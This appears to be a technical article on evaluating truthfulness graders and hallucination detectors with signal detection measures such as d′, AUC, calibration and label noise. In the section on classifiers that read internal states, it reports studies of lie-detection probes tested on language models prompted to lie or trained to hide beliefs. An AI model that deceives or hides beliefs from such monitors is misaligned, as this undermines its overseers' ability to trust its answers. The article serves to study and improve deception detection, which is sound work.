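AUC also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would choose. Suppose a developer monitors 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are false. At F = 0.20, the grader raises 19,800 false alarms, about 20 times the number of false claims. The developer will probably want F to be 0.01 or less, which is the leftmost hundredth of the plot.

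Graders with the same AUC can differ a lot in that region. At F = 0.01, a grader with an AUC of 0.88 catches 26% of false claims if it has A's d′ and equally wide bell curves, 36% if the evidence varies more for false claims (s = 0.8), and 16% if it varies more for true claims (s = 1.25).

Riesthuis and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the curves before comparing AUCs. They suggest measuring the partial AUC, the area under only the relevant part of the curve, if the curves cross. Another option is to report H at a fixed F. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this at F = 1%, except for test sets with fewer than 100 negative cases, where a single false alarm would exceed the limit. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) acknowledges that real lie detectors need strict limits on false alarms, but uses AUC as its main measure and leaves those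 limits to future work.

The choice of metric can change which grader looks best. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares monitors that flag families of questions on which a language model is sensitive to physics shortcuts. The monitor with the highest AUC, 0.77, missed 71.4% of the sensitive families at a threshold that allowed a 10% false alarm rate. A simpler baseline with a lower AUC missed 64.3%. The difference is about five families out of 70, so it could be due to chance.

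### Classifiers that read a model's internal states

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called internal states or activations. A probe is a small classifier that turns these numbers into a score, such as the probability that an answer is wrong. Detecting false or unsupported statements is a different task from detecting lies, but probes for either task raise the same problem of choosing a threshold.

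Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute tested lie detectors in *Did you lie?* (2026). They fixed each detector's threshold at the level that flagged 1% of a model's answers to ordinary requests. They then tried the detectors on models prompted to lie about trivia, and on 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The "Apollo" probe averages its scores over the words of an answer. The "Did-You-Lie" probe reads the model's internal state as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. A third detector uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F.

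| Detector | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apollo** | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| **Did-You-Lie** | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| **Unrelated questions** | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

On the trained models, the two probes had the same AUC, but the Apollo probe was close to useless at its fixed threshold. Its balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that H exceeded F by only four percentage points. If the scores follow equal-variance bell curves, an AUC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold, so a better threshold might recover about half of what the Apollo probe lost. But finding that threshold would take labeled examples of the new kind of lie, which a developer looking for hidden lies is unlikely to have. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because Cooney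 and colleagues had to infer what the models believed, mainly from the models' written reasoning.

Small details in setting a threshold can greatly change the measured hit rate. The paper that introduced the Apollo probe reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold using scores for individual tokens (words or parts of words), although an answer's score is the average across its tokens. With the threshold corrected, the hit rate on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. Moving a threshold doesn't change the AUC, so the AUC alone would not have revealed the error.

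In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tried to detect answers containing statements that the supplied documents did not support. Their probe reads the internal states of a separate "observer" model as that model processes the documents, the question and the answer, so it also works on answers from models whose internal states are secret. It reached AUCs of 0.879 to 0.894 with four different observers. Asking the same observers whether the answer was unsupported gave AUCs of only 0.418 to 0.728, although the researchers tried only one, untuned prompt.

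They left the threshold at 0.5 and measured performance with F1, which combines H with precision, the share of flagged answers that were unsupported. Over the whole test set, where 34.9% of answers were unsupported, the threshold was nearly ideal, and the best probe had an F1 of 0.763. On answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, where only about 10% were unsupported, F1 fell to about 0.40. But F1 depends on prevalence, so Grader A's F1 would fall from 0.74 to 0.44 between those two settings even with H and F unchanged. The probe's drop therefore shows that its flags became less trustworthy, but not that it became much worse at telling supported answers from unsupported ones.

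Rarity explains less of the drop in precision in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), which tests fake-news classifiers that read only the text of articles. When the topics changed, the share of articles in the class being detected fell from 46% to 12%. One classifier's AUC stayed high, but its precision fell from 99% to 70%. The reported figures imply that its hit rate (H) fell from 98.8% to 95.0%, while its false-alarm rate (F) rose from 0.6% to 5.5%. If both rates had held steady, precision would still have been about 96%, so most of the drop came from the nearly tenfold rise in F.

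Even the AUC can fall on new data. When Rathmayr and colleagues applied their probes to a second dataset, AUC held up on question answering (0.837 to 0.943) but dropped to between 0.643 and 0.704 on summaries. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) suggests that this happens because the pattern that marks a correct answer differs from one dataset to another. The internal states still contained the information, since probes trained separately on each dataset did well. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie probes on four language models and found that reading more of a model's internal states did not always help with types of lie that a probe had not trained on.

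A probe can also reach a high AUC by using cues other than truth. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares each probe with a classifier that sees only the text, and treats the probe's result as suspect if their AUCs differ by no more than 0.05. Some results with AUCs above 0.85 failed this check. Pooling answers from different models can inflate AUC too. Among the models Rathmayr and colleagues tested, the share of answers with unsupported statements ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%, so a probe can gain by detecting which model wrote an answer. Their best probe had an AUC of 0.894 on the pooled answers, but averaged 0.857 when each model's answers were evaluated separately.

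### Discrimination and calibration

A grader is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the claims it calls 80% likely to be false are false. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group claims by score, find the gap between the average score and the actual share of false claims in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of claims in its group.

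A grader can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. If 30% of claims are false, a grader that gives every claim a 30% chance of being false is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. Halving all of a good grader's scores ruins its calibration but leaves its AUC unchanged, because the claims stay in the same order.

*HalluScan* (2026) found a milder version of this among six hallucination detectors. The best calibrated had an ECE of 0.083 but came fourth on AUC. The detector that came second on AUC, with only 0.638, had an ECE of 0.372. When it gave scores between 0.05 and 0.20, the actual hallucination rate was between 39% and 69%.

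Calibration matters because it makes the threshold easy to choose. If a claim has probability q of being false, answering "false" is the cheaper risk when

q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

This restates the earlier rule for the best threshold. The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, and about 0.05 if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

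Unlike d′ and AUC, a calibrated probability depends on the prevalence of false claims, so it becomes inaccurate when the prevalence changes. Suppose a grader's scores are calibrated on a set of claims of which 35% are false, and a developer then uses the grader on a set of which only 10% are false. If the evidence is otherwise similar, the odds that a claim is false are about a fifth of what the score implies. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the developer should raise the threshold for calling a claim false from 0.5 to about 0.83.

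### Temperature and a model's confidence in its own answers

Cacioli's study mainly tested whether a model's temperature setting works like a threshold. Three small models each answered 8,000 trivia questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The models in effect graded their own answers by log-probability, with correct answers as the signal.

Between the lowest and highest temperatures, AUC rose by 0.071 to 0.146 in all six combinations of model and dataset. Temperature therefore did more than move the threshold, which would have left AUC unchanged. With false answers as the signal, the criterion also fell from about 2.9 to 1.4, which means the bias toward "true" weakened.

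On one dataset, Llama-3-8B-Base's AUC rose from 0.751 at the lowest temperature to 0.857 at the highest, while its share of correct answers fell from 59.2% to 33.6%, so the rise in AUC did not reflect greater knowledge. Cacioli explains that higher temperatures spread out the log-probabilities and so separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly. Higher temperatures also change the answers. A model that makes more errors, many of them obvious, can get a higher AUC for spotting them, so AUCs for self-grading are hard to compare unless the answers are the same.

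The unequal spreads in his data produce slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 on plots of z(H) against z(F). If false answers are treated as the signal instead, the slopes are above 1, as for the last of the three hypothetical graders with equal AUCs. Using these models' confidence to flag wrong answers at a low false-alarm rate would therefore catch fewer of them than the AUC suggests.

Cacioli also argues that calibration error alone can mislead. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a slightly lower ECE than Mistral-7B (0.089 against 0.112), but Mistral had the higher d_a (1.97 against 1.39), so he considers Mistral the better discriminator. However, Llama had the higher AUC (0.773 against 0.713), and he warns that Mistral's d_a depends heavily on how he grouped the scores. His general point about calibration holds, but this pair of models is weak evidence for it.

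There is also some doubt about what the log-probabilities measure. When Cacioli had the models score the reference answers, they usually gave these no higher probability than their own wrong answers. But they clearly separated the same reference answers from randomly chosen wrong ones, with a d_a of 1.7 to 3.4. So the models had some information about what was true, but the log-probabilities could fail to show it when a model's own wrong answer was fluent.

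### Graders that abstain

A grader with a confidence score can also decline to label the claims it is unsure about. It then has two thresholds and labels only the claims that fall outside them. Grader A's ratings show the effect:

| Claims that Grader A labels | Coverage | Errors among labeled claims |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | 100% | 20% |
| **All except those rated "possibly"** | 65% | 10.8% |
| **Only those rated "certainly"** | 34.5% | 4.3% |

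Coverage is the share of claims that get a label. The ratings are the same in every row, but the error rate falls by almost four-fifths from the top row to the bottom one, so an error rate means little without the coverage. The other measures have the same problem. In the middle row, A catches 89% of the false claims it labels but only 58% of all the false claims. Calculating d′ from the labeled claims alone would raise it from 1.68 to 2.48, because that leaves out the hard claims.

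Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, choose the cut-off to cap the error rate. They run an LLM judge on answers whose correctness they already know and count the errors among the verdicts each possible cut-off would accept. They then calculate an upper limit on each cut-off's true error rate, allowing for chance. For example, 10 errors in 100 accepted verdicts give a limit of about 16% with 95% confidence. Among the cut-offs whose limit stays below the cap, they pick the one that accepts the most verdicts. If the judge's confidence in its verdict on a new answer is too low, it searches the web and tries again, and if its confidence is still too low, it abstains.

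Average error rates stayed at or below the cap in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset, but the share of answers the judge could label varied widely. Error rates alone therefore don't show how useful a grader is. With a cap of 20%, the judge Qwen3-8B could label 7% of one model's answers to the Natural Questions dataset from memory and 82% when it could also search. With a cap of 10%, it could label only 2%, even with search.

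The cap relies on new answers resembling those used to set the cut-off, although error rates stayed below it when Badshah and colleagues repeated the web searches about three months later and got many different pages. Their main results also rely on another language model to mark each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference. The cap applies to misses and false alarms together, so where 90% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer meets a 20% cap with full coverage.

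## How many claims and graders a study needs

Researchers estimate H and F from a sample of claims, so d′ and c would come out differently on another sample. Grader B's d′ of 2.36 depends heavily on its count of two false alarms. Its d′ would have been 2.63 with one, 2.19 with three, and infinite with none. Before concluding that B discriminates better than A, whose d′ is 1.68, we need to know how much d′ varies by chance.

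### The standard error of d′

Gourevitch and Galanter (1967), in *A significance test for one parameter isosensitivity functions*, gave the usual approximation for large samples:

Var(d′) ≈ H(1 − H) / [n_f × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n_t × φ(z(F))²].

Here n_f is the number of false claims, n_t is the number of true claims, and φ(z(H)) is the height of the standard normal curve at z(H). H(1 − H)/n_f is the sampling variance of a proportion, and dividing it by the squared height converts it to the z scale. The curve is low in the tails, so a small change in a proportion there moves z a long way. The two terms add because the false and true claims are separate samples. The square root of the total is the standard error.

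| | φ(z(H)) | φ(z(F)) | Variance from false claims | Variance from true claims | Standard error of d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader A** | 0.280 | 0.280 | 0.0204 | 0.0204 | 0.20 |
| **Grader B** | 0.381 | 0.048 | 0.0163 | 0.0836 | 0.32 |

More than four-fifths of B's variance comes from the true claims. Testing B on 200 more true claims, without adding false ones, would therefore cut its standard error to about 0.21.

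If A and B had labeled separate samples, the standard error of the difference between them would be √(0.0408 + 0.0999) = 0.375. The gap of 0.68 is 1.8 times that (p = 0.07), so it isn't significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 1.41. Four times as many claims would halve the standard errors, making the same gap 3.6 standard errors. A study needs about 240 claims of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this size. With 100 of each, the chance is about 44%.

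The standard error of the criterion, c, is half that of d′, or 0.10 for A and 0.16 for B. A and B differ in c by 0.87, nearly five standard errors of the difference. The 200 claims are therefore enough to show that B has a stricter criterion for answering "false", but some doubt remains about whether B discriminates better.

The approximation is not always accurate. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, calculated the exact distribution by listing every possible pair of counts with its probability. He found that the usual confidence interval is quite accurate when d′ is at most 2.5 and there are more than 50 to 100 trials of each kind. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices of the signal detection*, tested the formula as researchers use it, with observed rates in place of the unknown true ones. It overestimated the variance most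 when d′ was high, samples were small and the criterion was far from neutral. With a d′ of 3, a criterion of 0.5 or −0.5 and 30 trials of each kind, the average estimate was 140% too high. They recommend Miller's method instead.

B's criterion is more extreme than any in the simulations, so B's standard error is worth checking. Miller's method gives about 0.305, slightly below the 0.32 in the table, and the gap between the graders is still not statistically significant.

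### Comparing graders on the same claims

That comparison treated A and B as if they had labeled different claims, when in fact they labeled the same 200. If the sample happens to contain many easy claims, both graders benefit, and part of the luck cancels when we subtract one d′ from the other. The variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B). The covariance depends on how often the two graders give the same claim the same label. For the false claims it is

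(share that both label "false" − H_A × H_B) / [n_f × φ(z(H_A)) × φ(z(H_B))],

and the true claims add a matching term with F in place of H.

Suppose A caught all 62 false claims that B caught, and B's two false alarms were also among A's 20. The standard error of the difference then falls from 0.375 to 0.306, and the gap becomes significant (p = 0.03). If the graders' errors are unrelated, the standard error stays at 0.375. If their "false" labels overlap as little as the totals allow, it rises to 0.40.

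Whether the difference between two graders is significant therefore depends on the overlap as well as on their hit and false-alarm rates. Readers cannot check significance from H and F alone, so researchers should release each grader's label for every claim.

### When a rate is 0 or 1

A rate of 0 or 1 makes d′ infinite because the normal curve never reaches zero. A grader can get such a rate by luck. If B's true false-alarm rate is 2%, it will get through 100 true claims without a false alarm about 13% of the time.

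The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to every count of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, whether or not any of them is zero. H becomes (hits + 0.5)/(n_f + 1), and F changes in the same way. On the original data this lowers A's d′ from 1.68 to 1.66 and B's from 2.36 to 2.27. A rival rule changes only the extreme counts, replacing 0 with 0.5 and n with n − 0.5. Miller also tried replacing 0 with 0.0001, to see how much the arbitrary constant mattered. If B had caught 62 of the 100 false claims and made no false alarms, the three rules would give:

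| Correction | Adjusted F | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| **Log-linear** | 0.00495 | 2.88 |
| **Replace 0 with 0.5** | 0.005 | 2.88 |
| **Replace 0 with 0.0001** | 0.000001 | 5.06 |

The first two agree because they use nearly the same constant. Nothing in the data favors that constant over a smaller one.

Estimates of d′ are even less reliable for a grader that makes no errors. Under the log-linear correction, its d′ is 3.96 on 20 claims of each kind, 5.16 on 100 and 6.58 on 1,000, so the value depends mostly on the number of claims. It is safer to use the absence of false alarms to put an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. A grader with a false-alarm rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of making no false alarms on 100 true claims. If we take B's H of 0.62 as given, making no false alarms on those claims would support a d′ of at least about 2.2, with no upper limit.

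*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values of d′* (Hautus, 1995) compared the first two rules by simulation. The log-linear rule was usually less biased, and its average estimate was always below the true value. The other rule could err in either direction. With a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the log-linear rule averaged 2.98 and the other rule averaged 3.12. Suero and colleagues prefer the rule that changes only extreme counts, because it leaves most data alone. They also repeat an objection that Hautus simulated unrealistically lax observers. That objection seems weak, because Hautus also simulated unbiased observers and the log-linear rule did better there too.

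A larger sample makes the choice matter less. Miller suggests that 50 to 100 trials of each kind are probably enough if d′ is below 3, but that a d′ near 5 may take 1,000. He also warns against comparing d′ values from samples of different sizes. In 5,000 simulated experiments, people in one group had 20 trials of each kind, people in another had 80, and everyone's true d′ was 2.56. The group with fewer trials had a significantly higher average d′ in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance.

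### Why more labels may add little information

The formulas so far treat each label as independent evidence, which is wrong when several labels concern the same claim. Suppose a developer runs an LLM judge five times on each of 100 false and 100 true claims, producing 1,000 labels. If the judge mislabels a claim once, it will probably mislabel it again. If m labels of one claim have a correlation of r, they are equivalent to m/[1 + (m − 1)r] independent labels. With r = 0.8, five labels are equivalent to 1.19. For a judge with A's rates, entering 500 labels for false claims and 500 for true claims into the earlier standard error formula would give 0.09, when the correct figure is about 0.185. If the temperature setting makes the judge repeat itself exactly, the extra runs add no information.

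A similar problem arises when many graders label the same claims. If 50 people label the same 20 claims, a few unusually deceptive claims may mislead all of them. Recruiting 500 more people would give a very precise estimate of how accurately people judge those 20 claims, but little new information about other claims. Labels from one grader are also correlated, because a strict grader is strict on every claim.

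Psychologists often calculate one score per person and then compare the scores with a t-test. This accounts for differences between people but treats the items as fixed. Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues examined this practice in research on how well people judge their own memory. They found that it substantially inflated the false positive rate when items varied at random, whichever accuracy measure they used.

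### Generalizing to new claims, new graders or both

Resampling by claim is enough for a developer who has chosen one LLM judge and wants to know how it will do on other claims. A computer draws 100 false claims at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and does the same for the true ones, keeping all of each claim's labels with it. It recalculates d′, repeats the process a few thousand times and uses the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. If several claims came from one long answer, the computer should draw whole answers, because errors on claims from the same answer may be related. For B, about 13% of these samples would contain no false alarms, so the method still needs a correction for extreme rates. The method supports conclusions about new claims from the same source, but only for the graders in the study.

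A mixed-effects probit model can cover new graders as well. It predicts each label directly:

P(grader g labels claim i "false") = Φ[−(c + c_g) + (d′ + d_g) × x_i + u_i],

where x_i is ½ for a false claim and −½ for a true one. Without the extra terms, this gives the earlier formulas for H and F. The terms c_g and d_g are grader g's departures from the average criterion and discrimination. The term u_i is the tendency of claim i to attract "false" labels from everyone. The model estimates how widely these effects vary and includes that variation in the uncertainty of d′ and c. A grader with no false alarms needs no correction, because the model pulls its estimate toward those of the other graders.

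*A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) applied the model to judgments of whether people on video were lying. The data were synthetic but had the properties of a real experiment, with 106 judges and 40 trials per judge. The estimated d′ was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.38. If all 4,240 judgments had been independent, the interval would have extended only about 0.08 either side of the estimate.

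Zloteanu and Vuorre attribute the uncertainty to differences between judges, but the small number of videos is a more likely cause. Differences between judges could produce such a wide interval on their own only if individual d′ values had a standard deviation of about 1.9, which is hard to believe when the average is zero. If the small number of videos is the cause, 40 more videos would have reduced the uncertainty far more than another 106 judges.

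Radiologists have dealt with the same problem for decades, since their studies usually have several readers interpret the same patients' images. In the standard model, described by Smith and Hillis (2025), in *MRMCaov for R User Guide*, reader j's score with imaging method i is

score_ij = μ + τ_i + R_j + (τR)_ij + ε_ij.

Here μ is the overall average, τ_i the effect of the method, R_j the reader's general skill, and (τR)_ij the reader's particular aptitude for that method. The errors ε_ij are correlated because the readers saw the same patients. The jackknife can estimate these correlations by leaving out one patient at a time and recording how the scores change together. For truthfulness graders, the two methods might be checking claims with and without a search engine.

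Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, show how the number of patients a study needs depends on whether its conclusions should apply to new patients, new readers, or both. They used a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan, and calculated how many patients a similar study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC. With five readers, it would need 126 patients to support conclusions about new patients seen by those same readers, and 213 to support conclusions about new readers as well. Six readers would reduce the 213 to 170, but with three readers even 2,000 patients would not be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for generalizing to both new patients and new readers. Researchers can also treat the patients as fixed and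 the readers as a sample, which supports conclusions about new readers but only on those patients.

The choice of measure also matters. The same MRI data give three different p-values, all from analyses that treat both readers and patients as samples:

| Measure | Spin-echo MRI | Cinematic MRI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC from the raw ratings** | 0.941 | 0.897 | 0.052 |
| **AUC from fitted bell curves** | 0.952 | 0.911 | 0.13 |
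| **H at a fixed rating threshold** | 0.920 | 0.822 | 0.02 |

Only the difference in H is significant, and H alone can't show whether readers discriminated better with spin-echo images or just reported more tears. Researchers who choose their measure after seeing the results can easily find a difference like this, so they should choose it beforehand.

These methods assume that a study's graders represent a larger population. That makes sense for radiologists or trained annotators. It is less clear what population three LLM judges would represent, especially if two came from the same company, so a study of them should probably limit its conclusions to those three.

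### Averaging d′ and pooling counts

With several graders, researchers can calculate d′ for each one and take the average, or add up their counts and calculate d′ once. The results differ because z is a curved function, so averaging the rates before applying z gives a different result from averaging afterward. For A and B, the average d′ is 2.02. Their pooled counts are 142 hits on 200 false claims and 22 false alarms on 200 true ones, which give a d′ of 1.78.

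Pooling can lower d′ even when every grader discriminates equally well. If two graders both have A's d′ of 1.68, but one has a criterion of 1 and the other −1, their hit rates are 44% and 97%, and their false-alarm rates are 3% and 56%. The pooled rates are 70% and 30%, which give a d′ of only 1.06. Different thresholds lower the pooled d′ just as a drifting threshold lowers a single grader's, and adding more claims would not fix this.

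Pooling over claims has a similar effect. Rouder, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Signal detection models with random participant and item effects*, showed that pooling data in memory research makes researchers underestimate ability, however large the sample. Morey (2008) found that pooling confidence ratings also distorts estimates of how widely the evidence varies, which can mislead researchers about whether the two bell curves are equally wide.

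If the claim effects u_i in the mixed model follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a single grader's d′ calculated from counts pooled over claims is smaller than its d′ in the model by a factor of √(1 + σ²). With σ = 0.75, Grader A's 1.68 would correspond to 2.10 in the model. The 2.10 measures how far truth and falsity separate the evidence after the model removes each claim's own tendency to look false, while the 1.68 measures separation across the whole mixture of claims, which determines A's hit and false-alarm rates in use. Studies that report different versions of d′ aren't directly comparable.

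Someone combining published studies often has only the average hit and false-alarm rates and how much they varied between people. Botella and Suero (2019) devised a way to estimate the variance of d′ from those figures while allowing people to differ in both discrimination and criterion. The method had some bias in their simulations, but the combined estimate of average discrimination was very accurate.

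Pooled rates are still the right ones for some purposes. If a company sends each claim to whichever annotator is free, the pooled H and F are the rates it will get, even if no single annotator has them.

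## Where the true and false labels come from

A confidence interval doesn't account for wrong labels, so a study with thousands of badly labeled claims gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Researchers get labels by writing false claims themselves, asking experts, comparing answers with a reference, or counting votes. All of these methods produce some wrong labels, which can make a grader look better or worse than it is.

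### Claims made false on purpose

The simplest way to be sure that a claim is false is to introduce the error yourself. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) took sentences from long research reports written by AI agents and changed them, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. They only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error, which is much quicker than researching a claim from scratch.

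Edits don't always change a claim as intended. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite scientific claims so that they overstated their evidence, for example by removing a hedge or extending a result to a wider population. Three people compared each rewrite with the original without knowing which was which. In 246 of 288 pairs, a majority agreed that the rewrite claimed more. Without this check, about 15% of the labels would have been wrong. The least reliable type of edit, which restated a single observation as a general rule, worked only 58% of the time.

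Falsified claims can also contain signs of how they were made. Chen and colleagues examined a dataset whose labels follow directly from how each text was produced. A simple program that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, picked the correct text in 99.6% of pairs, so a grader could score almost perfectly on this dataset without understanding the texts. Even without such signs, deliberate errors may be easier or harder to spot than the errors models make on their own, so a d′ measured on one kind may not apply to the other.

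### Expert research

Unless a claim was falsified on purpose, someone has to find out whether it is true. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check AI-written reports on questions in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists labeled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

That is worse than it sounds, because four-fifths of the hidden claims were unsupported, so someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have been right 80% of the time. If any label other than "supported" counted as a rejection, the specialists' H was at most 76%, and only 51% if they got all the supported claims right.

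The specialists did much better as auditors. When an AI system disagreed with a label, it had to submit its evidence, and a specialist decided whose case was stronger. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. But the labels now depend partly on AI systems' arguments. If an AI system persuades a specialist of something false, its mistake becomes part of the ground truth, and similar systems will score better for repeating it.

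Published benchmarks contain wrong labels too. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a check of about 1,000 cybersecurity questions where many language models gave the same answer, but not the official one. An automated verifier looked up sources and found that the official answer was wrong in 238 cases and right in 653. Because the check covered only questions where models contradicted the official answer, the overall error rate is probably much lower than 24%. Some disputed claims have no right label. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) puts ambiguous claims in a separate dataset instead of forcing a label on them.

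### Matching answers to a reference

Most tests of hallucination detectors use quiz questions that come with short reference answers. For example, the reference for "The River Yarra flows through which city?" is "Melbourne". A model might answer that the river flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. That answer is true, but the reference doesn't mention Victoria.

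Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two standards that would label this answer differently. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains anything the reference doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific detail that is false. "Melbourne" alone, "Sydney", and "Melbourne, founded in 1950" each get the same label under both standards. The labels differ when a correct answer adds true details missing from the reference.

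To find out how much this matters, they had three small language models answer 300 questions each. A human annotator checked all 900 answers for factual correctness, starting from the reference and searching further when the reference was not enough. The annotator judged 401 of the answers to be hallucinations. A second annotator independently labeled 300 answers and agreed with the first on 271 (90.3%). Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81. It was lowest, at 0.69, on questions from TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit common misconceptions.

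Seven LLM judges then labeled the same answers under different instructions. One instruction defined a hallucination by reference faithfulness and another by factual correctness. Pooling the published error counts across the three answering models gives these rates, measured against the human labels:

| Judge | F, faithfulness | Misses, faithfulness | F, factual | Misses, factual | d′, faithfulness | d′, factual |
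|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 76% | 1% | 15% | 12% | 1.61 | 2.22 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 56% | 12% | 19% | 30% | 1.03 | 1.39 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 51% | 4% | 12% | 16% | 1.75 | 2.17 |
| **Llama-3-8B** | 43% | 27% | 5% | 65% | 0.78 | 1.24 |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | 36% | 15% | 10% | 34% | 1.38 | 1.68 |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 34% | 12% | 13% | 22% | 1.55 | 1.88 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% | 2.20 | 2.30 |

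Under the faithfulness instruction, the judges were answering a different question from the human annotator, and GPT-5.4 rejected about three-quarters of the correct answers. The factual instruction cut its false-alarm rate to 15% but increased its misses. All seven judges had fewer false alarms and more misses under the factual instruction, but their d′ also rose, so the new instruction did more than shift their thresholds.

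A more capable judge doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the most advanced of the seven judges, but under the faithfulness instruction GPT-5.4 had the highest false-alarm rate and Claude had the lowest. Valjakka and colleagues don't know why. Perhaps GPT-5.4 applied the instruction literally while Claude mostly judged whether the answers were true.

The factual instruction was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. So Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured version of each instruction and tried all four on GPT-5-mini:

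| Standard | Form | F | Misses | Cohen's κ with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Faithfulness** | Short | 53.3% | 3% | 0.41 |
| **Faithfulness** | Structured | 63.5% | 4% | 0.31 |
| **Factual correctness** | Short | 12.0% | 17% | 0.71 |
| **Factual correctness** | Structured | 11.2% | 15% | 0.74 |

The definition of a hallucination accounted for nearly all of the difference. The short factual version adds only that true information missing from the reference is not a hallucination.

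In another experiment, they cut correct answers down to the part that answered the question, which reduced the median length from 51 words to 12. On these 138 answers, GPT-5-mini's false-alarm rate under the faithfulness instruction fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Extra details therefore caused more than half of the false alarms, but something else caused the rest.

Older labeling methods did worse. The trained classifier, which checks whether an answer follows from the reference, rejected 94% of the correct answers but missed only 1% of the hallucinations. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, had the opposite problem, rejecting 13% of the correct answers and missing 49% of the hallucinations. Matching software can also fail to recognize a correct answer, as happened in Cacioli's trivia study.

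These results come from short quiz answers by small models, and longer answers seem harder to label. With the factual instruction, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

### How wrong labels lower d′

Suppose Grader A labels 100 false claims and 100 true ones, but the ground truth is wrong about 10 of each. Suppose also that these errors are independent of A's. The 100 claims marked false in the ground truth then include 90 false claims and 10 true ones. A rejects 80% of the 90 and 20% of the 10, or 74 in all, so its measured H is 0.74. By the same reasoning, its measured F is 0.26, and its d′ falls from 1.68 to 1.29.

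In general, let a be the share of claims marked false that are really true, and b the share of claims marked true that are really false. The measured rates are

H′ = (1 − a)H + aF and F′ = (1 − b)F + bH.

| | d′ with correct labels | d′ with 10% wrong in each class |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A** | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| **Grader B** | 2.36 | 1.56 |
| **A perfect grader** | Infinite | 2.56 |

A perfect grader appears to make mistakes whenever the labels are wrong. Wrong labels reduce d′ more for grader B (H = 0.62) than for A, because they raise B's measured F from 0.02 to 0.08, and d′ is very sensitive to changes in F when F is small. B's lead over A in d′ shrinks from 0.68 to 0.27. B's measured criterion also falls, from 0.87 to 0.63, so B looks less reluctant to answer "false" than it is.

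Wrong labels distort measured accuracy more when false claims are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false and the labels are again wrong for 10% of each class. Of the 180 claims labeled false, only 90 are false. A's measured H is then 0.50, and its measured d′ is 0.82, less than half its true d′.

If we know a and b, we can undo the damage:

H = [(1 − b)H′ − aF′]/(1 − a − b) and F = [(1 − a)F′ − bH′]/(1 − a − b).

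The two annotators in Valjakka and colleagues' study disagreed on 9.7% of the answers. If they were equally reliable and made unrelated mistakes, each was wrong about 5% of the time. Correcting for those mistakes would raise GPT-5.4's d′ under the factual instruction from 2.22 to about 2.7. But both annotators worked from the same reference answers, so they probably made some of the same mistakes, which don't show up as disagreements. GPT-5.4 was also given the reference answers, and if it repeated the annotators' mistakes, its measured d′ could be too high instead of too low.

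### When the grader and the labels share mistakes

If A makes the same mistake as the labels on all 20 mislabeled claims in the earlier balanced set, each shared mistake counts as a correct answer. A's measured H rises to 0.90 and its measured F falls to 0.10, so its d′ is 2.56, the same as a perfect grader would get with these labels.

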